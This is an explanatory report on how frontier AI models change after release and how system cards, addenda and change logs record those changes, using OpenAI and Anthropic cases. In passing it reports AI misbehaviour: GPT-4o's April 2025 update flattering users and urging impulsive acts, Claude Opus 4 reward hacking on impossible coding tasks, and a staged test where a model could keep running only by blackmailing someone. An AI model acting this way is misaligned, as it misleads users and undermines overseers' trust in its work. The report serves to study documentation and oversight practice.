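# Documentation structures for frontier models that change after release

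## How a released model changes and which documents describe it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable in existence when it is released. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini, publish documents that describe what each of their frontier models is for, how it scored on tests, which dangers the developer looked for and what protections are in place. Much of this material appears around launch day and describes the model as it was then or shortly before. After launch, the developer retrains the model, rewrites the instructions that a product sends to it, adds tools and filters, and sometimes swaps in a different model under the same name. Anyone who reads the launch document six months later has to work out how much of it still applies.

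Some of these texts are release documents, which describe one model version and come out at or near its release. Others are standing documents, which cover several models or the developer's general practices and stay in force across releases. How quickly a release document goes out of date depends on what the developer changes.

### What can change after launch

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces from a given input. One fixed set of weights is a snapshot; developers also use the word "checkpoint". More training produces a new snapshot, which need not get a new name. OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in text before it answers, on 5 December 2024. In a footnote to the web edition of its o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) reported that it launched an improved o1 on 17 December. Customers still saw the name o1.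 (A better-known case is GPT-4o in April 2025, when OpenAI described an update only in release notes.)

A model's name may be a pointer that the developer moves from one snapshot to another. Other companies' software reaches OpenAI's models through an API, a programming interface, by giving a model name such as "chat-latest". OpenAI's reference page for that name, *Chat Latest*, describes it as whichever "Instant" model ChatGPT currently uses and warns that the snapshot behind it will change regularly. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records replacements on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, so a program that sent an identical request the day before and the day after any of those dates reached different snapshots. The rule for choosing the snapshot also changed. In June the name led to the latest Instant model, but by August it led to the latest model for paying ChatGPT users.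 OpenAI's *chat latest*, another copy of the reference page, explains that snapshots let customers lock in one version, but it lists only chat-latest as a snapshot. Customers who want a stable model have to choose a different name, as OpenAI advises for production software.

A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* said that short model names moved to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release. Anthropic now states that, from the 4.6 generation onwards, a name such as claude-sonnet-4-6 permanently refers to one snapshot, and that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing name. The older name claude-sonnet-4-5 has the same format but is still an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version.

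A fixed snapshot leaves everything around it free to move, and the clearest illustration comes from Anthropic's own products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a post of April 2026, traces a run of complaints about Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, to three changes:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting that governs how long the model thinks before answering, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Users found the product less intelligent, and most of them stayed on the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
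- On 26 March it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had sat idle for over an hour. A bug made the clearing repeat on every later turn, so Claude lost track of why it had chosen its earlier steps. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product places ahead of the user's own words. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Anthropic removed it four days later, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

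None of this changed the weights. According to Anthropic, the API was also unaffected, so the company's promise about model names held throughout. A record of snapshots alone would have shown no change between early March and late April. The episode also suggests that a developer may misjudge which changes are minor. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression from the prompt line, and the drop appeared only when Anthropic removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. The bug had passed human and automated code review, as well as tests of the whole system.

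Adding tools changes what a model can do, even if its weights stay the same. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added computer use to its Agents API, a service for building AI agents, which let agents complete tasks in a browser that OpenAI hosts. OpenAI's entry for this change lists no new model. Results from a risk test run without a browser would be weak evidence about an agent that has one.

Safeguards are the protections around a model, such as classifiers that screen its input and output, monitoring, and limits on who gets access. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI introduced automatic review in the same service. If the customer switches it on, a model approves or denies an agent's requests to use tools based on the conversation's intent and the risk. An action that went ahead the day before could then be denied, even though the agent's own model had not changed.

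Fixing ordinary software faults can also change how a released model behaves. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded how both models handled pictures. It recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations. Test results can therefore become outdated within three days, even when the model's name stays the same.

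### The documents

Today's release documents descend from the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one- to two-page record to accompany any trained machine-learning model. They worried that people who adopted a model had no standard way to learn where it failed. Commercial face-recognition systems, for example, were already in use when researchers found that they made more errors on darker-skinned women. A card would name the developer, date and version, describe the intended and out-of-scope uses, explain the tests, and break down the results by factors such as age, sex and skin type, alone and in combination.

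The model card, as Mitchell and colleagues first proposed it, has a field for the model's version and how it differs from earlier ones, so that users can match known bugs to the right version. One of the two worked examples compares versions 1 and 5 of a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed poorly on comments containing several identity terms, including "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 performed more evenly. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that developers should update the card with each new release. This advice assumes that changes arrive as numbered releases, but a developer can add a length limit to a system prompt without issuing a new version number.

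*EvalCards* (2025), a later proposal for reporting test results, notes that the template's guidance also predates current general-purpose models and provides no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments. Developers have filled that gap with the system card, a longer release document that also covers safeguards, risk findings and the product around the model. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) credits Meta with introducing public-facing system cards in 2022, with an early example on how Instagram ranks its feed. Meta reasoned that a card for one model leaves out parts of the system around it. OpenAI later used the name for its GPT-4 safety document. The terms are still used loosely, and Google DeepMind often gives the title "model card" to documents that contain a good deal of system-safety material.

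A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which severe risks it tests for, at what thresholds, and what it does when a model reaches them. OpenAI (2024) called its Preparedness Framework a "living document" in the original PDF of the o1 system card. At that time the framework covered four categories of risk (cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and the model's autonomy), and OpenAI could deploy a model only if it rated "medium" or lower after mitigations. The framework sets the threshold, and the system card reports one model's ratings. When OpenAI revises the framework, the ratings in older cards keep their wording even though the scale behind them has changed. Anthropic has a further kind of document, a periodic Risk Report on catastrophic risk across its deployed models.

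For a smaller update, a developer may write an addendum, which reports what differs from an earlier card and relies on that card for the rest. This avoids repetition, but readers need both documents, and any gap in the earlier card carries over to the addendum.

A change log is a dated list of what the developer altered in a document or a model, and its usefulness depends on what the entries include. For the image bug of September 2026, OpenAI explained what had gone wrong, which models were affected, and what customers should do. In its entries for chat-latest, OpenAI gives the date it swapped the snapshot and recommends another model for production, but it does not describe how the new snapshot differs from the old one or report any tests.

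In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to design a document that changes with the system it describes. They borrowed the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to describe any system whose developer keeps adjusting it in response to use. They considered using a series of model cards but rejected the idea for several reasons. The effects of a deployed system shift with each update, and an update can undo earlier efforts to limit harm. Model cards also leave out why the designers chose a method and what evidence would prove their assumptions wrong. Finally, users often reach a model through an interface that stays the same while the model behind it changes, as with chat-latest.

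As a remedy, Gilbert and colleagues proposed a six-part report whose new element is the last part, on maintenance. In it, designers state how often they will revisit the report and which events would trigger an earlier revision, such as a safety metric leaving its permitted range or a demand for an audit from a group entitled to make one. They also keep a log of what they changed, when and why, with reference to earlier reports. Gilbert and colleagues considered this log the key difference from other machine-learning documentation. They wrote a sample report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and meant to improve from user feedback. Their questions included how often Meta would retrain the model and what outputs would lead Meta to take it offline. The scheme's weakness is that it relies on designers to maintain the record over time but, as an academic template,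 has no way to enforce this.

### The o1 system card of December 2024

OpenAI's system card for o1 shows that even on release day, a document can include test results from a version other than the one released. The card came out with the model on 5 December 2024. In it, o1 solved fewer hacking exercises than o1-preview, the earlier version it replaced, with 13% against 25% at university level and 13% against 16% at professional level. OpenAI attributed the difference largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. It also said in the card that the model in the Preparedness tests was "near-final", and that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had evaluated an earlier checkpoint. It did not list which versions were used in the other tests.

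Outsiders had to guess which results in the system card applied to the released o1. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, a newsletter post from that month, thezvi quoted an OpenAI employee who explained on social media that the Preparedness tests had run on an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well than the released model. The post concluded that the card was largely not about the released o1. On 11 December, thezvi had asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model, and had received no substantive answer two days later.

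On 19 December, OpenAI added a section to the card's web edition that named two snapshots, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release. OpenAI had used the released snapshot for the tests of disallowed content, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), hallucination, bias, chain-of-thought safety and other languages. External red teaming, in which outside experts attack the model, and the Preparedness evaluations had used the near-final snapshot.

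On this evidence, thezvi was half right. The post attributed the disallowed-content results to another checkpoint, but they came from the released model. It also presumed that METR had tested the final o1, contrary to the original card. A close reader erred in both directions, which suggests how little anyone could establish from the card's first edition. But the most serious criticism stands, because the risk ratings on which permission to deploy depended came from a snapshot that OpenAI did not release.

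OpenAI's defence was carry-forward, which means relying on an earlier version's test result for a later version without repeating the test. OpenAI argued that the earlier results still applied because the base model was the same and the later training had brought only incremental gains in following formats and instructions. This may well be correct, but OpenAI had blamed instruction-following for o1's weaker hacking scores, so even those gains could have changed the result. The section gives no comparison of the two snapshots that would settle the matter.

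By the time the explanation appeared, a newer o1 had been out for two days, and OpenAI stated in the footnote that the card did not cover it or any future update. The top of the web page still read "Updated: December 5, 2024". A footnote dates the new section, but a change to the introduction is undated. The introduction now credits a training method called deliberative alignment, which the original PDF does not mention, and the reference for it has an access date of 21 December. A reader can detect this edit only by comparing the two editions. Samadi observes that the move from fixed PDFs to web pages creates problems with versioning and with preserving earlier claims.

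OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, published in January 2025, was better than the card before it. It listed a near-final and a launched snapshot and specified that the risk recommendations from red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants came from the near-final one. OpenAI ran all the other tests on the final model. Readers therefore know which snapshot each result came from at launch, but a developer may change the weights, prompt, tools or safeguards a week later. The question for any later model is whether a reader can establish what the developer tested, on which snapshot and with which safeguards, and whether the finding still holds.

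## GPT-4o in April 2025, an update described only in release notes

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers call this pattern sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within a week. The only documentation released with the update was a three-sentence entry in the release notes, so readers could not tell what OpenAI had changed or tested.

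### The update and its withdrawal

The fullest account of the update is OpenAI's post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). Since launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each one, it trained the model further on example answers, then used reinforcement learning to make answers that scored well on a set of reward signals more likely.

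The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

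None of this appeared in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The entry for 25 April mentions better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive. It gives no test results or limitations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on social media that day that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reports that OpenAI shared no new benchmarks because the improvements were hard to quantify. OpenAI later said that it had not proactively announced the update, which seems to conflict with Altman's post.

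The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday saw that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old model, the new model, and the new model with an altered prompt. The release notes record the update and its reversal but not the prompt change.

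*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the episode, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and gave few details. The programmer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin" but was much happier with the second post, which he compared to a good postmortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025).

### What the tests missed

Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test the model on a fixed set of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and habits with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because A/B tests of this kind draw partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had just added the same feedback to the training, so the new version could be expected to get good ratings.

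The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users seeking harmful help. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide, but nothing in the deployment process measured whether the model agreed with people too readily. The company was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, and its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but this work had not produced a test for the people who approved releases.

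The one warning came from expert testers, staff who spent time talking to the model. Some worried about its tone and style, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions, a decision it has since called wrong.

### What a supplement could have recorded

OpenAI had not measured sycophancy, so an addendum written on 24 April could not have included a sycophancy score. One that accurately reported the offline evaluations and the A/B test would have made the update look safer than it was.

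OpenAI still left out a good deal that it knew. It could have disclosed that it had added a reward signal based on user ratings and that it had released the model despite some expert testers' reservations. It could also have disclosed that it had not tested for sycophancy, which its own Model Spec, the standing document on how its models should behave, discourages. Researchers had been publishing on sycophancy in language models for at least two years, and many would have known how to test a model trained to please its raters.

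In August 2024, OpenAI wrote in its release notes that users tended to prefer an updated version of GPT-4o, and that working out how to measure and communicate changes in behaviour was a research problem. This is a fair excuse for describing an update's effects vaguely, but not its causes, because a developer knows which reward signals it has added.

Fuller documentation might not have stopped the release, because the people who approved the update already knew about the testers' reservations. Publishing it would mainly have helped outsiders, who would have had some idea of where to look for the problem on the first day.

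### The image-generation addendum

One month earlier, OpenAI had documented another change to GPT-4o far more thoroughly. On 25 March 2025 it added image generation to the model and published the *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the "marginal risks" of this feature. These risks came from three abilities that set GPT-4o apart from DALL·E, OpenAI's earlier image generator. GPT-4o could transform images that users uploaded, produce photorealistic images, and follow detailed instructions, including how to render text and diagrams.

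The addendum describes the safeguards in the order they apply to a request. The chat model can refuse to start an image, classifiers can block the prompt, and further checks can block the finished image. OpenAI hired outside testers to attack the system, turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test, and reported the results with and without the chat model's refusals. The refusals raised the share of cases without a policy violation from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the share of acceptable requests that the system did not refuse from 94.1% to 85.6%.

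It also reports that the classifier that looks for photorealistic children in uploaded images found 97% of them, but that a fifth of the images it labelled as showing children did not. It explains that OpenAI had tuned the classifier to treat doubtful cases as children.

In a footnote, OpenAI states that the launch did not trigger any Preparedness evaluations beyond those originally run for GPT-4o. This is carry-forward, and the footnote does not give a reason for it or identify a model snapshot. OpenAI had already updated the model several times by then. It updated the model again on 27 March, two days after the addendum, and recorded the change in the release notes.

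The addendum's results could go out of date in the same way. The first safeguard it describes is the chat model's refusals, which depend on the model's training, and the April update retrained that model. On 12 May OpenAI also changed GPT-4o's system instructions so that it would call the image tool more reliably when users wanted a picture. Either change could have affected how often the model refuses, but the May entry in the release notes gives no new refusal figures.

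OpenAI treated the two changes differently because of its rules at the time. It wrote system cards for "big new launches" and arranged red teaming for frontier models and risky new product surfaces. Image generation was clearly a new surface. The personality change fit neither rule, although it reached people who were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

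In its post of 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch and to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process. It also promised to announce updates to the models in ChatGPT, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to include known limitations when it did. Readers can check these two documentation promises against the release notes.

| Date of change | Change | Entry at the time? | Known limitations? |
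|---|---|---|---|
| Early June 2025 | New o4-mini snapshot | No, only when OpenAI withdrew it on 6 June | None, but the entry gives the reason for withdrawal |
| 7 June 2025 | More natural voice mode | Yes | Yes, including lapses in audio quality and invented sounds |
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant retrained to respond to distress | Yes | No |
| 10 January 2026 | Shorter thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking | No, only on 4 February | No, though OpenAI admits that one reduction was accidental |
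| 22 January 2026 | More conversational personality for GPT-5.2 Instant | Yes | No |
| 16 March 2026 | Fewer teaser phrases from GPT-5.3 Instant | Yes | No |
| 28 May 2026 | New response style for GPT-5.5 Instant | Yes | Only that the canvas editing tool is no longer available |

OpenAI has largely kept the first promise, with at least two lapses, but has mostly neglected the second. The voice entry shows what OpenAI had in mind, down to mentioning stray noises that resemble advertisements, but the later entries on personality and style list improvements, much as the 25 April 2025 entry does.

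The pattern extends beyond OpenAI. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API. Eight kept public release notes or change logs, but only three or four (the paper gives both figures) documented changes in how an existing version behaved. Two flagged changes that were relevant to safety. One person did the scoring and a second checked the evidence, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain.

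Abraham and Bucknall propose three update triggers. A large shift in dangerous capabilities or refusals would require full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and any change to a component such as the system prompt would require a logged notice. Under this scheme, OpenAI would have had to log the prompt change of Sunday 27 April. The drift trigger would have applied to the update itself only if the standard set of prompts used to measure drift happened to bring out sycophancy.

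### How outsiders detect undocumented changes

When developers do not describe a change, outsiders can ask a model the same questions on two dates and compare the answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) did this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, testing the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on mathematics, sensitive questions, programming and visual puzzles.

The mathematics result drew the most attention. Chen and colleagues asked each snapshot to work out step by step whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and its average answer shrank from 821 characters to about four. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many people took GPT-4's drop as proof that it had got worse.

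The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model that always answers "prime" would score 100% without doing any arithmetic, and one that always answers "composite" would score zero. When they tested both versions of GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed prime and the June version almost always guessed composite. Even when the March version listed the divisors it needed to check, it did not seem to check them. The model's habit of answering had changed, but the test could not show that it had lost the ability to identify primes, because on this evidence it never had that ability.

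Chen and colleagues later revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, which is about what a model would score by always giving the same answer. The March score is too high for a model that always answered "prime", so the revised result does not fully agree with Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, possibly because they had left out composites with a factor below 30, which are easy to spot. Both groups found that the June version no longer reasoned step by step when asked to.

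The objection is to how the change was interpreted, and it doesn't dispute that the change happened. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that software built on a model can break when the model's behaviour shifts, even if its abilities do not. In the programming task, for example, the June snapshots added formatting marks around their code, and the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. A one-line change log entry about the formatting would have warned customers.

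A newer study, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), measured sycophancy directly. In 56 conversations of 20 turns each, GPT-4o and GPT-5 replied to another language model playing a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Research assistants graded every reply for behaviours such as flattery, pushback and referral to outside help. The balance of good and bad behaviour reversed completely between two tests of the same API name, gpt-5-chat-latest, two months apart. OpenAI can point that name at a new snapshot, so the reversal may reflect an ordinary replacement. The samples were small, with 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and the graders agreed only moderately.

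Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT. Automated monitoring generally uses the API, but according to Neowin the April 2025 update was at first available only in ChatGPT, so monitoring through the API would have missed it. To test the chat interface, the research assistants had to copy and paste each message.

A fixed name does not rule out drift either. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) examines a Claude 4.6 model, which is covered by Anthropic's promise about model names. During the study, one component of the model's measured bias halved while a related one held steady, and the model began refusing two veterinary questions. The researchers could not tell from outside what caused these changes.

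Cheaper methods check only whether a model has changed. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and some APIs return these probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) collected them every hour for more than four months from 189 API endpoints and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected models with openly published weights, which users might expect not to change. For APIs that hide the probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which even a tiny change in the model sharply alters how often it gives each answer. Either method can detect a change quickly, but neither shows what changed or whether it matters.

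Tests for change can also raise false alarms, because a model may answer the same question differently on the same day. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues measured this, with rates of 2.8% and 7.0%, but that neither they nor Kirgis and colleagues stated how small a change their tests could detect.

Outside testing also cannot show that a model is the one its safety document describes. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine companies lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one the company evaluated. Six had terms of service that restricted, or could plausibly restrict, benchmarking. Verification is technically easier than these findings suggest. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a code computed from its contents, so an evaluator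 who notes the code can later check that the same version is still running.

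## Addenda to a launch document in 2025, from Claude Opus 4.1 to GPT-5.2

Between August and December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI released several updated models and documented most of them in addenda to earlier cards. These addenda were much more detailed than the three-sentence note that came with GPT-4o's April update. Anthropic's addendum for Claude Opus 4.1 relies on one earlier document. OpenAI's addenda for the GPT-5 series rely on one another, so by December anyone checking a single claim might need four of them.

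### Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 as an update to Claude Opus 4, which came out in May with a long system card for the Claude 4 models. Anthropic's 22-page *System Card Addendum* (2025) focuses on the differences between the two versions. Readers need the Claude 4 card for the full test methods, the threat models (accounts of who might cause which harm with a model's help) and the reasons for the model's safety level.

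| Area | What Anthropic did for Opus 4.1 | Result compared with Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Reran tests of single replies, in English only | Harmless replies rose from 97.27% to 98.76% |
| Acceptable requests on sensitive topics | Reran the tests | Refusals went from 0.05% to 0.08%, within the margin of error |
| Child safety, political bias | Ran similar tests | Similar, no figures given |
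| Misuse of coding and computer control | Reran the tests | Similar, no figures given |
| Alignment | Ran 1,160 simulated conversations | About 25% less cooperation with extreme misuse |
| Biology, AI research | Ran automated tests only | Small changes in both directions |
| Hacking | Ran a subset of the tests | Solved 18 of 35 challenges, up from 16 |
| Trials with human participants, expert red teaming | Skipped | No new result |
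| Testing by government partners | Skipped | Relied on the findings for Opus 4 |

Anthropic disclosed that it had skipped a second suite of AI research tests, a survey of how its own staff use the model, and tests on which earlier models already scored too high to be informative.

Anthropic carried forward the government partners' earlier findings and gave a reason for doing so, which OpenAI had not done in its image-generation addendum. It argued that the findings remained relevant because the improvements over Opus 4 were incremental. The automated results support this. Opus 4.1 solved an average of 18.4 out of 42 hard software-engineering problems, up from 16.6 for Opus 4 but below Anthropic's 50% threshold. It scored 0.48 on creative biology questions, compared with 0.47 for Opus 4, with a margin of error of 0.09. It did worse than Opus 4 in a test of speeding up low-level code.

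The argument is weaker for alignment. Anthropic ran only a "lightweight" assessment there because it had built Opus 4.1 with a method it expected to preserve Opus 4's behaviour. It does not describe that method, so readers cannot judge whether the expectation was reasonable. One of the alignment tests, a staged scenario in which a model can keep running only by blackmailing someone, used versions still in training. Anthropic disclosed this and called those versions "extremely similar, but not identical" to the released models.

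Like OpenAI in April, Anthropic had no score for sycophancy, but it disclosed that its alignment scores did not measure the trait directly. It wrote that the two versions seemed similarly sycophantic.

Two footnotes in the addendum correct the Claude 4 card. One concerns reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the letter of a task through a loophole, for example by writing code that just prints the expected answer. In May, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4 cheated in 5% of cases when given impossible programming tasks and told not to cheat. The correct figure was 19%, and Opus 4.1 cheated in 18%. Without the correction, readers comparing the two models would have concluded that cheating had more than tripled, when it had barely changed. The other footnote corrects scores from a test of whether a model can help someone get past the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

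Readers see a correction in an addendum only if they open the addendum. Finding the right edition of the base document also takes some care, because the addendum links to the Claude 4 card at two different file addresses without explaining the difference.

### When Anthropic had to repeat its risk tests

Anthropic could skip so much because of its safety framework at the time. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. This meant that at least one of two conditions held:

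- The model performed notably better on automated tests in risky domains, by the equivalent of at least a fourfold increase in effective compute. This measure of training effort counts better methods as if they were extra computing power.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. Anthropic counted calendar time because it had no metric for how much these methods added.

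The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could also order an assessment at their discretion. A model that fell below the standard needed no further testing.

Anthropic states that Opus 4.1 met neither condition and that the company ran the automated risk tests voluntarily. Readers can check the claim about time from the release dates, which are only about three months apart. Anthropic published no estimate of compute, so readers cannot verify that claim, although the small changes in test scores are consistent with it.

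Anthropic's policy sensibly compared a new model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment, which was not necessarily the last one released. Suppose a developer releases three updates in a row, each equivalent to a 1.6-fold rise in effective compute. No single update comes near a fourfold rise, but together they amount to 4.1 times the original, so the third would have needed a full assessment. The six-month condition also limited how old an inherited result could become.

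Both conditions, however, concerned capability. An update could make a model much more sycophantic without improving its performance in any risky domain, so one like GPT-4o's might not have met either condition. Anthropic's behavioural tests of Opus 4.1 partly covered such changes, but the trigger did not require those tests.

The policy also shows how a standing document can go out of date when it describes current models. In it, Anthropic wrote that "at present" all its models had to meet AI Safety Level 2, its baseline safeguards and security measures. Later that month, Anthropic released Opus 4 under the stricter Level 3 as a precaution.

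### The GPT-5 series

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a full system card, which became the base for later documents. In that card, OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but activated the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

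On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, the default model in ChatGPT, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) on sensitive conversations followed on 27 October. It compares the 15 August and 3 October versions, making it unusually clear which snapshots OpenAI tested.

OpenAI had created two tests for this update and also ran them on the older August version. One covers conversations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the other covers unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. The scores measure how often the model avoided answers that OpenAI's policies prohibit. They rose from 0.273 to 0.926 on the mental health test and from 0.507 to 0.976 on the emotional reliance test. A document written weeks after a change can therefore include a comparison that was impossible when the older version came out.

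Interpreting these gains requires some caution because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which made the August version likely to score poorly. OpenAI also warned that the error rates did not represent ordinary use.

The addendum also reports that accuracy on a set of short factual questions fell from 0.46 to 0.44, and that the rate of invented answers rose from 0.49 to 0.52. These differences are small, and the addendum gives no margins of error.

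OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), dated 12 November, covers two new models in four pages. OpenAI describes their safety mitigations as "largely the same" as those in the GPT-5 card and does not list the exceptions. It also says that its baseline safety evaluations, which it runs before a release, now include the mental health and emotional reliance tests. This change in general practice will also affect later models, but OpenAI recorded it in documents about particular releases.

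OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on harassment, hateful language and sexual content. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.883 on mental health, down from 0.944 for the October version.

OpenAI wrote much less about severe risks in the GPT-5.1 addendum. In a single paragraph, it said that it continued to treat GPT-5.1 as High in biology and chemistry, and that the models had no plausible chance of reaching High in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. It published no scores for these assessments and had tested "near-final" checkpoints, as it had with o1 a year earlier.

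### Scores that change between documents

The October and November addenda both report results for the same dated versions of GPT-5 Instant, but the numbers differ.

| Test | Version | 27 October | 12 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 15 August | 0.507 | 0.688 |
| Emotional reliance | 3 October | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| Mental health | 15 August | 0.273 | 0.251 |
| Mental health | 3 October | 0.926 | 0.944 |
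| Personal data | 15 August | 0.876 | 0.966 |
| Jailbreaks | 15 August | 0.926 to 0.967, by type of prompt | 0.683 overall |
| Jailbreaks | 3 October | 0.957 to 0.981, by type of prompt | 0.850 overall |

The version names include dates, so the models had presumably not changed. The differences probably came from changes to the questions, the grading or both, though some of the smaller ones may be due to chance. OpenAI had warned in October that its new tests "may evolve over time", but in November it did not explain the differences.

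A likely explanation for the jailbreak scores came a month later, in the document for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI had removed the examples that all its models consistently handled safely, which made the set harder and lowered the scores. It also repeats the November scores for the October version and GPT-5.1 Instant, which suggests that OpenAI was already using the harder set in November. Anyone who compared the two addenda before December might have thought that the August model had become much easier to jailbreak.

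Outsiders could not work this out for themselves because OpenAI published so little about the tests. Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title as the document, *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, called the addendum "somewhat frustrating". He complained that OpenAI gave "vanishingly little detail" about what its Production Benchmarks tested beyond the names of the categories. These benchmarks are OpenAI's internal set of difficult conversations and include the mental health and emotional reliance tests. To find out what the two newest categories meant, Willison had to go back to the October addendum, which he had missed when it came out and which had only a sentence on each.

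The GPT-5.2 document, published on 11 December, is much longer, at 26 pages. OpenAI says its approach to safety is "largely the same" as in the documents for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. It had already described GPT-5.1's mitigations as largely the same as GPT-5's, so there are two sets of differences that OpenAI doesn't state.

One exception appears further on. GPT-5.2 Instant refused fewer requests for sexualised text than earlier models, so OpenAI added "system-level safeguards" in ChatGPT. OpenAI reports that its tests suggest these safeguards help, but it does not describe them.

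The document is stronger on test results. OpenAI included scores for severe risks and based its conclusions about cybersecurity and AI self-improvement on final checkpoints. It also disclosed some large regressions. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 Thinking about a missing image and demanded an answer in a strict format, the model made up an answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking.

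For comparisons, OpenAI used "the latest versions" of older models and warned that their scores could differ slightly from those at launch. This was a reasonable way to compare the products people could use in December, but OpenAI did not identify the versions, so the "GPT-5.1 Thinking" in the December table may not be the same snapshot as in the November table.

### Why GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has its own card

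OpenAI documented GPT-5-Codex, a model for its programming agent Codex, in an addendum in September 2025, and did the same for GPT-5.2-Codex in December. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another Codex model, it published a separate document on 18 November, the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025). The card's introduction does not explain why OpenAI didn't use an addendum for this model.

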